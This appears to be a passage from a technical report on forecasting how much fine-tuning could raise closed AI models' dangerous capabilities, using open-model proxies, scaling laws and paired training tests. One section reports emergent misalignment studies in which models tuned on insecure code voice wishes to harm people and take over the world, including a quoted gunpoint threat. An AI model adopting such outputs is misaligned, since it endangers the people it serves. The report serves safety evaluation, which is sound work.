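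An evaluator can't copy the method exactly for a closed model, because developers don't publish pretraining loss, and losses measured on different texts aren't comparable. A benchmark scale like Ruan's is the obvious substitute for loss, though nobody seems to have tested the method with one.

### How the gain changes with model strength

There is less evidence on SFT than on RL. The most useful general finding is that the room for improvement depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models were already close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following.

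Model size also mattered more for knowledge than for reasoning. By the end of the period studied, the best models with 13 billion parameters reached an estimated 94% on the mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their lead. A stronger target model should therefore stay ahead of a tuned proxy on dangerous tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, as many in biology do, but its lead is less secure on tasks that depend on reasoning.

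Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had much more control over the models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because they trained them all from scratch on chess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on human games, then trained with SFT and RL on puzzles. SFT on the winning moves alone raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every size. But when models were allowed 16 attempts, its benefit shrank in the larger ones, where SFT with worked reasoning did better. The trend across a series can therefore depend on the kind of examples used for tuning. Among models of one size, those with more pretraining always stayed ahead after SFT, which supports treating a tuned proxy's performance as a lower bound on what a stronger model could do, at least within one family.

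RL helped the stronger models more. For a given amount of RL, Shen and colleagues could predict the final score well from pretraining loss, and they approximated the improvement as

score = reference score + *B* × log₁₀(*C*/*C*ref)

where *C* is the compute spent on RL and *C*ref is a reference amount. *B*, the number of points from ten times as much RL, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. The larger chess models improved at the first attempt but hardly at all over 16 attempts, so an evaluator who fitted a curve to pass@16 would find almost no gain.

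RL may not work at all on the weakest models in a series. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a small Qwen model that started with a 0.3% success rate largely failed, while a 7B model that started at 3.5% improved after a delay. A smooth curve through both would be misleading. The evaluator can leave out models that almost never earn a reward, or give every model in the series the same SFT before RL.

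### A longer run and a different model

Some scaling laws for RL predict how a model will do if its training continues, and others predict how a different model will respond to RL. An estimate for a closed model requires the second kind, which is less well established.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study the first. They describe a run by

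*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start and *A* is the plateau. At *C*mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8B model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Repeating a smaller run three times gave plateaus within about 2 points of the average.

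An evaluator who has to stop early could use such a curve to estimate how much more the proxy would have gained, but the run must already be long by then. Khatri and colleagues usually discarded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line because their runs were too short to identify the plateau. Even at $4.50 an hour, the rate used earlier for an older chip, 50,000 GPU-hours cost $225,000.

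The plateau depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated plateau from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower plateaus, so an evaluator who chooses a method based on short trials may choose the wrong one.

The curve for one model doesn't predict the curve for another. Scout's performance plateaued much higher than the 8B model's, and it surpassed the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws across model sizes to future work.

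Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested both kinds of prediction on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their law for the error rate *L* of a model with *N* parameters, after an amount *X* of training data or compute, is

log *L* = −*k*(*N*) × log *X* + *E*(*N*), with *k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

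The early steps of a run predicted the rest of it well. Fits to the models up to 32 billion parameters also predicted the learning efficiency, *k*, of the 72B model. This second result is much closer to what a proxy study needs, but the law has no formula for *E*(*N*), the level of each model's curve. An evaluator would have to estimate that level some other way to forecast the target's score.

One of the transfer rules assumes that a given increase in training removes the same share of errors from both models. Under the law, this holds if the models have the same *k*, but Tan and colleagues found that *k* rises with size, so the rule will tend to underestimate a larger target. Suppose *N*₀ is 10 billion, and some increase in training data removes 20% of a 7B model's errors. The same increase would remove about 38% of a 72B model's errors and about 41% of a 700B model's. In the experiments,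 the rise in *k* also levelled off above 32 billion parameters.

Since earlier RL can shrink the gain from more of it, a series that orders models by ability alone may mix two opposing effects.

### When the curve misleads

The closed model is usually stronger than any open model in the series, and researchers have tested extrapolation only over fairly small increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which didn't involve fine-tuning, predicted benchmark scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. Snell and colleagues extrapolated successfully to models trained with two to four times more compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, which is well outside the range of these tests, though compute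 is only a rough guide when comparing model families.

A second danger is that ability can jump between generations of models. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the best post-trained open models of one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%, but on mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. The estimated best score for a 13B model on the hard mathematics test rose from 3% at the earliest date in their data to 94% at the latest, so a curve from an old series can be worthless for a new target. They also checked only within the range of compute that the older models covered, which doesn't test whether a curve holds for stronger models. A series of open models released before the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 might have given no sign of it.

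If the test saturates, the curve may fit well and still be of little use. If the strongest tuned models score 93%, 96% and 98%, almost any curve predicts a score close to 100% for the target, whether the target is slightly or far better than the open models. The ability scale can saturate too. If the target gets nearly everything right on the benchmarks used to build the scale, it could belong anywhere beyond the strongest open model, so the evaluator needs harder benchmarks to place it.

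A series of models from a single family gives a deceptively good fit, because little except size varies within it. Tan and colleagues' law fitted both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the two families' curves had different heights despite sharing a shape. After RL, Llama 70B solved about 50% of the held-out problems and Qwen 72B about 59%. Adding families makes the fit look worse but gives a more realistic estimate of the error to expect for a closed model from another developer.

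### Holding out the strongest open model

An evaluator can check the whole procedure on open models before applying it to the closed one. They set aside the strongest open model, fit the curve to the others and write down a forecast of the strongest model's tuned score. They then fine-tune that model and compare its score with the forecast. Writing the forecast down first, as Ruan and colleagues did, prevents the evaluator from choosing a curve because it happens to fit the result.

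In the invented example, when the curves are fitted to the three weaker models, the forecast for the fourth is 40% with the higher ceiling and 38% with the lower one. The fourth model actually scores 40%, which is close enough to both forecasts that neither curve can be ruled out. Telling them apart would require a standard error of about 1 point, and therefore a test of about 2,400 questions, even ignoring the errors in the other three scores.

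The check was also too easy, because the fourth model is only 10 units stronger than the third, while the target is 20 units stronger than the fourth. A fair check has to extrapolate at least as far as the real forecast does. With seven open models whose strengths range from 70 to 130, the evaluator could fit a curve to the five models up to 110 and forecast the one at 130. Repeating this with other cut-offs shows how quickly the error grows with distance, and that error is a better basis for the target's forecast range than the statistical uncertainty of one fitted curve.

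The evaluator should also hold out each family in turn, since the target comes from a family that isn't in the series. Finally, the evaluator should compare the curve with a simpler baseline, the odds rule applied to the strongest remaining model. If the baseline predicts the held-out model just as well, the longer series has added work without improving the estimate.

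## Testing transfer by giving open and closed models the same training

Holding out an open model shows how well an evaluator can forecast one open model from others, but not whether closed models respond to training as open ones do. Testing that requires training a closed model, which outsiders can sometimes do through a commercial fine-tuning service, though only on the service's terms. In a paired test, the evaluator gives an open and a closed model the same data and the most similar training that the service allows, then compares the gains.

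### The paired test and its correction

The evaluator trains the closed model through its fine-tuning service and trains the open model twice. One of the open model's runs has no restrictions. The other matches the service by using the same kind of adapter, the same number of passes over the data and only the examples that the service accepts. This invented example uses the same starting scores as the one that introduced the transfer rules.

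| Model | Untuned | Tuned under the service's restrictions | Tuned without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Closed | 70% | 76% | Unknown |

The restrictions cost the open model 8 points. If they cost the closed model 8 points too, it would reach 84% without them.

Adding 8 points applies the simplest transfer rule to only the last part of the gain. Removing the same share of errors instead gives 80%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 81%. The three rules' estimates span 4 points, compared with 10 when the evaluator knew only the closed model's untuned score.

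The evaluator can also use the restricted runs to test the rules. The open model rose from 40% to 52%. Based on that rise, adding points predicts 82% for the closed model, the odds rule 79% and the error rule 76%. The closed model reached 76%. One pair can't establish a rule, but this result gives the evaluator some reason to prefer the error rule's final estimate of 80% to the odds rule's 84%.

All of these estimates assume that the restrictions hold back both models equally on some scale, which may not be true. A small adapter might hold back the closed model only a little if its earlier training already covered most of what the data contain. A filter that removes the most advanced examples might hold back the closed model more than the open one, because the closed model can already do the easy ones.

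The assumption is weaker still when the evaluator doesn't know what the restrictions are. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reported that OpenAI let customers set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, but didn't disclose whether it used LoRA. An evaluator who has to guess the hidden settings can try several plausible versions of the service on the open model and report the range. If the open model scores anywhere from 48% to 57% depending on the guess, the restrictions lower its score by 3 to 12 points, and adding those points to the closed model's score gives an estimate of 79% to 88%.

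The correction also needs a test with many questions. With 100 questions, the difference between scores of 52% and 60% has a standard error of about 7 points if the two scores' errors are independent, so the restrictions could easily have no real effect on the score. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points.

A service may also reject the training data if the capability is dangerous. The evaluator can then run the paired test on a similar but harmless skill, such as repairing programs in an obscure language instead of exploiting them. This tests whether gains transfer between the two models in general, but not whether they transfer for hacking. The choice of closed models is also shrinking, because OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning. Google's Gemini models are now the obvious candidates.

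### FineTuneBench and the effect of the service

FineTuneBench is an early comparison of closed models fine-tuned on the same data, but it includes no open model. In 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models on facts that the models couldn't have known or that contradicted what they had learned. The facts came from news stories published after the models were trained, descriptions of invented people, changes in medical guidelines, and invented new names for functions in Scikit-learn, a programming library.

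The researchers trained each model on question-and-answer pairs for up to 30 passes, changing only the batch size and the number of passes from the service's default settings. They then asked the original questions, along with questions that required the same fact in a different form. For example, the model had to write a line of code that used a new name it had been taught. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each model's best number of passes.

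| Question after training | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, original wording | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical guideline applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
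| New name used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The Gemini results in the table are more likely to mean that Google's service changed the models too little than that the models can't learn facts. When asked about the invented people, the tuned models mostly still answered that no such person was known. Wu, Wu and Zou suspect that the fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline such questions. Researchers could have tested this on an open model. If weak LoRA training left Llama giving the same non-answers and stronger training taught it the facts, the service would be the likely cause.

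The three OpenAI models received the same training data through the same company's service, but their results differed greatly. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 89% of the reworded questions about invented people, while the larger GPT-4o answered 19%. Wu, Wu and Zou take this as a sign that smaller models memorise new information more easily. The same gap would appear if the default settings suited the smaller model better. Either way, an evaluator who assumed that the generally stronger model would stay ahead after equal training would have been wrong on this test.

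Perfect recall was also a poor measure of learning. After training on the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024, a model gave the same temperature when the question named a date years in the future. A paired test that repeated the training questions would have shown near-perfect agreement among the OpenAI models and missed most of the differences between them. All five models are long out of date, so these figures are no guide to what today's services can do.

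### Capability tests on open and closed models

Several later studies trained open and closed models on the same task, usually to see which was more useful. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) comes closest to a controlled paired test. It trained GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. For example, a model might learn who a woman's husband is and, separately, where that man was born, then be asked where her husband was born. All four models recalled the individual facts. They answered the combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they could not. An evaluator who had trained only the two open models would have predicted both results for the closed models.

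In *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models*, Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a written software requirement into a test case with ordered steps. They used LoRA on three small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and tuned GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions through Microsoft's service. GPT-4o graded the output on nine aspects of quality. All the open models improved significantly, and a tuned 8B model did about as well as the untuned GPT-4.1 models. The GPT-4.1 family still scored highest overall, but its lead was much smaller after tuning, which suggests the open models gained more. Because GPT-4o was the only grader, the scores may have favoured the GPT-4.1 models.

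*RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025) tested fine-tuning on two Google models. After tuning a Gemini model on Romanian biology questions, the researchers applied LoRA to the open-weight Gemma 2 9B and saw similar gains in accuracy. Gemma rose from 52.9% to 64.1% on questions with one correct answer, from 34.6% to 57.0% on those with grouped answers, and from 22.6% to 29.1% on those with several correct answers. The scores after tuning are the best from repeated checks on the test questions, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

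The training settings chosen for an open model can matter as much as the hidden settings used for a closed one. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) trained models to reply in a conversational style. The share of conversational replies rose from 29.4% to 97.8% for GPT-4o mini, from 45.6% to 97.6% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 23.1% to 97.4% for Llama 3.2 1B. But under another configuration, with a learning rate of 0.0001, Llama reached only 46.1%, even with the largest amount of training. An evaluator who had tried only that configuration would have greatly underestimated how well the open model could learn the style.

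| Study | What the models learned | Did the open and closed models agree? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* | Combining new facts | Yes, in both success and failure |
| *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* | Biology questions in Romanian | Yes, gains of similar size |
| Moradi and colleagues | Writing software tests | Partly: the open models seem to have gained more |
| *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* | Conversational style | Yes with good settings, no with poor ones |

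The agreement is encouraging, but these are easy cases. The style scores agree partly because all three models reached the top of the scale, so their gains differ only because their starting scores did. The open models have at most about 9 billion parameters, and the closed ones were not the best of their time or have since been replaced. The training recipes often differ too. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 8B on grading short answers, but trained Llama with a compressed form of LoRA to fit it on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. The tests took 40 to 50 hours, which left no time to try other LoRA settings.

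### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and open models

The largest paired test measures a change in behaviour rather than a capability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task emergent misalignment.

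In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model for one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code, using LoRA with 32 columns in each *B*, as in the original study. They also trained a second copy of each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour a little. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

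Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the copy trained on insecure code scored. The figures for the open models are averages of two runs.

| Model | Parameters | Drop in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion (outside estimate) | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 |
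| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5, significant in one run only |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | −0.97, so it scored higher |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both runs. Most of the open models would have led an evaluator to predict GPT-4o's behaviour incorrectly, and one made by GPT-4o's developer showed an effect in the opposite direction. Qwen3-235B, the closest to GPT-4o in estimated size, showed about half the effect that GPT-4o did. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67, so a series of models would have given a better forecast than a single small proxy.

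The training data mattered as much as the choice of model. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Researchers could have predicted the direction of that result from a proxy of any size.

Part of the difference between GPT-4o and the open models may come from the training settings. When Schreiber and Goldstein tuned GPT-4o again at 0.03 times the service's default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but the drop in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. That change is larger than the difference between GPT-4o and either of the two consistently affected open models. For the open models, the researchers chose learning rates by rules of thumb. Their saved checkpoints showed that misalignment usually appeared only after a model had nearly finished learning the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1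 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet measurably misaligned. OpenAI's service didn't provide such checkpoints, so the researchers couldn't tell how much longer GPT-4o had trained after nearly learning the task.

Newer paired studies still train open and closed models with different settings. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with settings that OpenAI's service chose automatically, but fine-tuned two open models of 32 and 36 billion parameters with LoRA settings from earlier research. If the models respond differently, the settings could be the reason.

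Comparing only overall rates of bad behaviour can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets using the same procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ a lot in which behaviours they showed.

A tendency to threaten people is probably less stable under training than a skill such as writing exploits, because every large model can already write a threat and training only has to change how often it does. The capability studies above also show closer agreement between open and closed models. The misalignment results may therefore understate how well open models work as proxies for capabilities, but the sensitivity to learning rate is a concern for both capabilities and misalignment.

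### Adding the open model's change to a larger model

Two groups have developed a way to apply an open model's fine-tuning to a larger model without training the larger one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues call it emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues call it proxy tuning. It needs a small model in two versions, tuned and untuned. At every step of an answer, all three models score each possible next token, and the combined system uses

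log *p*(token) = log *p*(large, untuned) + log *p*(small, tuned) − log *p*(small, untuned) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the odds rule applied to single tokens. Suppose two tokens are possible, and fine-tuning raises the small model's probability of the right one from 10% to 40%. Its odds have gone from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6. If the large model gives the right token 20%, its odds rise from 1/4 to 3/2, and the probability becomes 60%.

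The formula has a theoretical justification, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) give in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × (distance of π from the original model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the penalty for moving away. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β) and rescales. The steps also work backwards: any fine-tuned model is the solution for a reward equal to β times the log of its probability divided by the original model's. Mitchell and colleagues take that implied reward from the small pair and apply it to the large model. They do so one token at a time, which is an approximation, because the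 exact rescaling would require adding up over all possible answers.

The method assumes, in effect, that the small and large models would learn the same reward from the same training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) could check how well this works because it used Llama 2, which researchers can tune directly at both small and large sizes. The table shows results for the 70B model after adding the difference between a tuned and an untuned 7B model.

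| Test and training | 70B untuned | 70B plus the 7B pair's change | 70B tuned directly | Share of the gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, trained on similar ones | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| Open-ended instructions, general chat training | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| School mathematics, trained on similar problems | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |
| School mathematics, general chat training | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
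| Short Python functions, trained on code | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Data-science programming, trained on code | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

Liu and colleagues report that the method closed 88% of the gap on average across five measures of chat training. It reproduced nearly all of the gain where training mainly taught the model how to answer, but less than a third of the gain in programming, which matters more for dangerous capabilities. On the data-science problems, the combination did worse than the tuned 7B model alone, which scored 53.6. An evaluator who used this method to estimate how much exploit training would help a closed model could therefore miss most of the gain.

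Mitchell and colleagues found a similar division in the Llama and Falcon families. The combination achieved nearly 70% of the large tuned model's advantage over the small tuned one in factual accuracy, but much less of its advantage in helpfulness. Knowledge seems to come mainly from the large model's pretraining, which the combination keeps, while some of the benefit of fine-tuning appears only when the large model itself is fine-tuned.

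The method still has an advantage over the transfer rules because it measures a working system's score, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the closed model would respond to training. If the system scores 60% on a dangerous task, anyone with the same access could already reach 60% by building the same system. Training the closed model directly might raise the score further.

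An evaluator needs the closed model's token probabilities to do this, ideally for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, whose interface gave only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they could only use multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on news articles relevant to the questions, which raised its score from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the change to GPT-3.5's output raised its score from 54.2% to 56.5%. Adding Llama's 8.8-point gain to GPT-3.5's original score would have predicted 63%. Nobody trained GPT-3.5 on those articles, so it is unknown which figure is closer to the score it would have reached.

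Access to token probabilities counts as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use these probabilities to work out details such as the width of a model's layers, which gives developers a reason to withhold them. Even if a service returns the probabilities, the evaluator should check that it does so at every step of a long answer and can continue a partial one, because otherwise the method can't be used on tasks that need reasoning. If each request supplies the probabilities for one token, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 requests.

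The original method also requires all the models to divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, the basic unit in which computers store text. The paper applied the change that tuning made to a 1B OLMo 2 model to Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different vocabulary. The combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

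In most of these experiments the large model had not been post-trained, but closed models usually have had a lot of post-training. Adding the difference between a raw open model and its chat version to a closed model would therefore apply the same kind of training twice. The evaluator should instead subtract the open model as released from the same model after the additional dangerous-capability training, so that only the effect of the additional training is transferred.

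### Having the developer train the target

Training the closed model directly avoids imitation and token arithmetic. The developer can run the evaluator's training itself, or let the evaluator train the model under supervision on the developer's machines.

Outsiders see the least when the developer runs the training, and the work can begin without a special interface. The evaluator supplies the data, the reward program if there is one, the range of settings to try and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Staff time is probably the main cost, except for RL on long tasks. The evaluator has to trust the developer to make a serious attempt, and Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who control the evaluation can report only the runs they choose.

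An evaluator can use an open model to check the developer's effort. The evaluator asks the developer to train the open model with the same software it uses for its closed model, then trains the same open model independently and compares the gains. If the evaluator gains 20 points and the developer gains 8, the developer's result for the closed model is probably too low as well. If both gain 20, the software at least works, although the developer could still have made less effort on its own model. The evaluator should also keep the test questions private and score the tuned model through an interface.

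Supervised access is more independent, because the evaluator can look at a failed run, change the settings and try again. It also takes more work from the developer, who has to build the interface, monitor its use and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with the experience or time to do this. They suggest borrowing from other industries: temporary accounts that expire, records of everything an evaluator does, on-site rooms for sensitive documents and one member of staff to coordinate the work. Secure enclaves, isolated parts of a computer that protect what runs inside them, might eventually let both sides keep their secrets. For now, they require all parties to be online at the same time, and they probably need to become more efficient before they can be used reliably on models this large.

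Under either arrangement, the tuned model is a hazard. If training works, the company's servers will hold a version of its best model that is better at hacking or biology than anything it sells. The parties need to agree beforehand who can query that version and when the company will delete it. In the first arrangement, the company also receives the evaluator's dangerous dataset. In the second, an evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

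No developer seems to have run an outsider's training plan on a closed model and published the result. OpenAI's anti-refusal training of o4-mini is the closest case, but OpenAI designed that training itself and published the comparison only for biology.

One such run would measure the target's gain directly, which no number of proxies can do. The three invented proxies gained 6, 15 and 25 points, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the target's gain is another draw from the same distribution, a forecast from the proxies' average has a standard error of about 11 points. With 30 proxies and the same spread, the standard error would still be almost 10 points, because more proxies improve the estimate of the average but don't reduce the uncertainty about how far the target lies from it. If repeated runs on the target vary by only about 2 points, as in Khatri and colleagues' RL study,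 even one run could be several times more precise than a forecast from all the proxies.

The evaluator should therefore use a single direct run for the training on which the proxies disagree most. The result can also improve later estimates. If the target gains 10 points where its proxies gained 15 on average, the evaluator can test whether the same ratio holds for the developer's next model. A developer that won't let outsiders train its newest model might allow a run on a model it is about to retire, because a leak would reveal less. This run would still test whether the developer's models respond to training as open models do, although a new training method could change the answer for its next generation of models.
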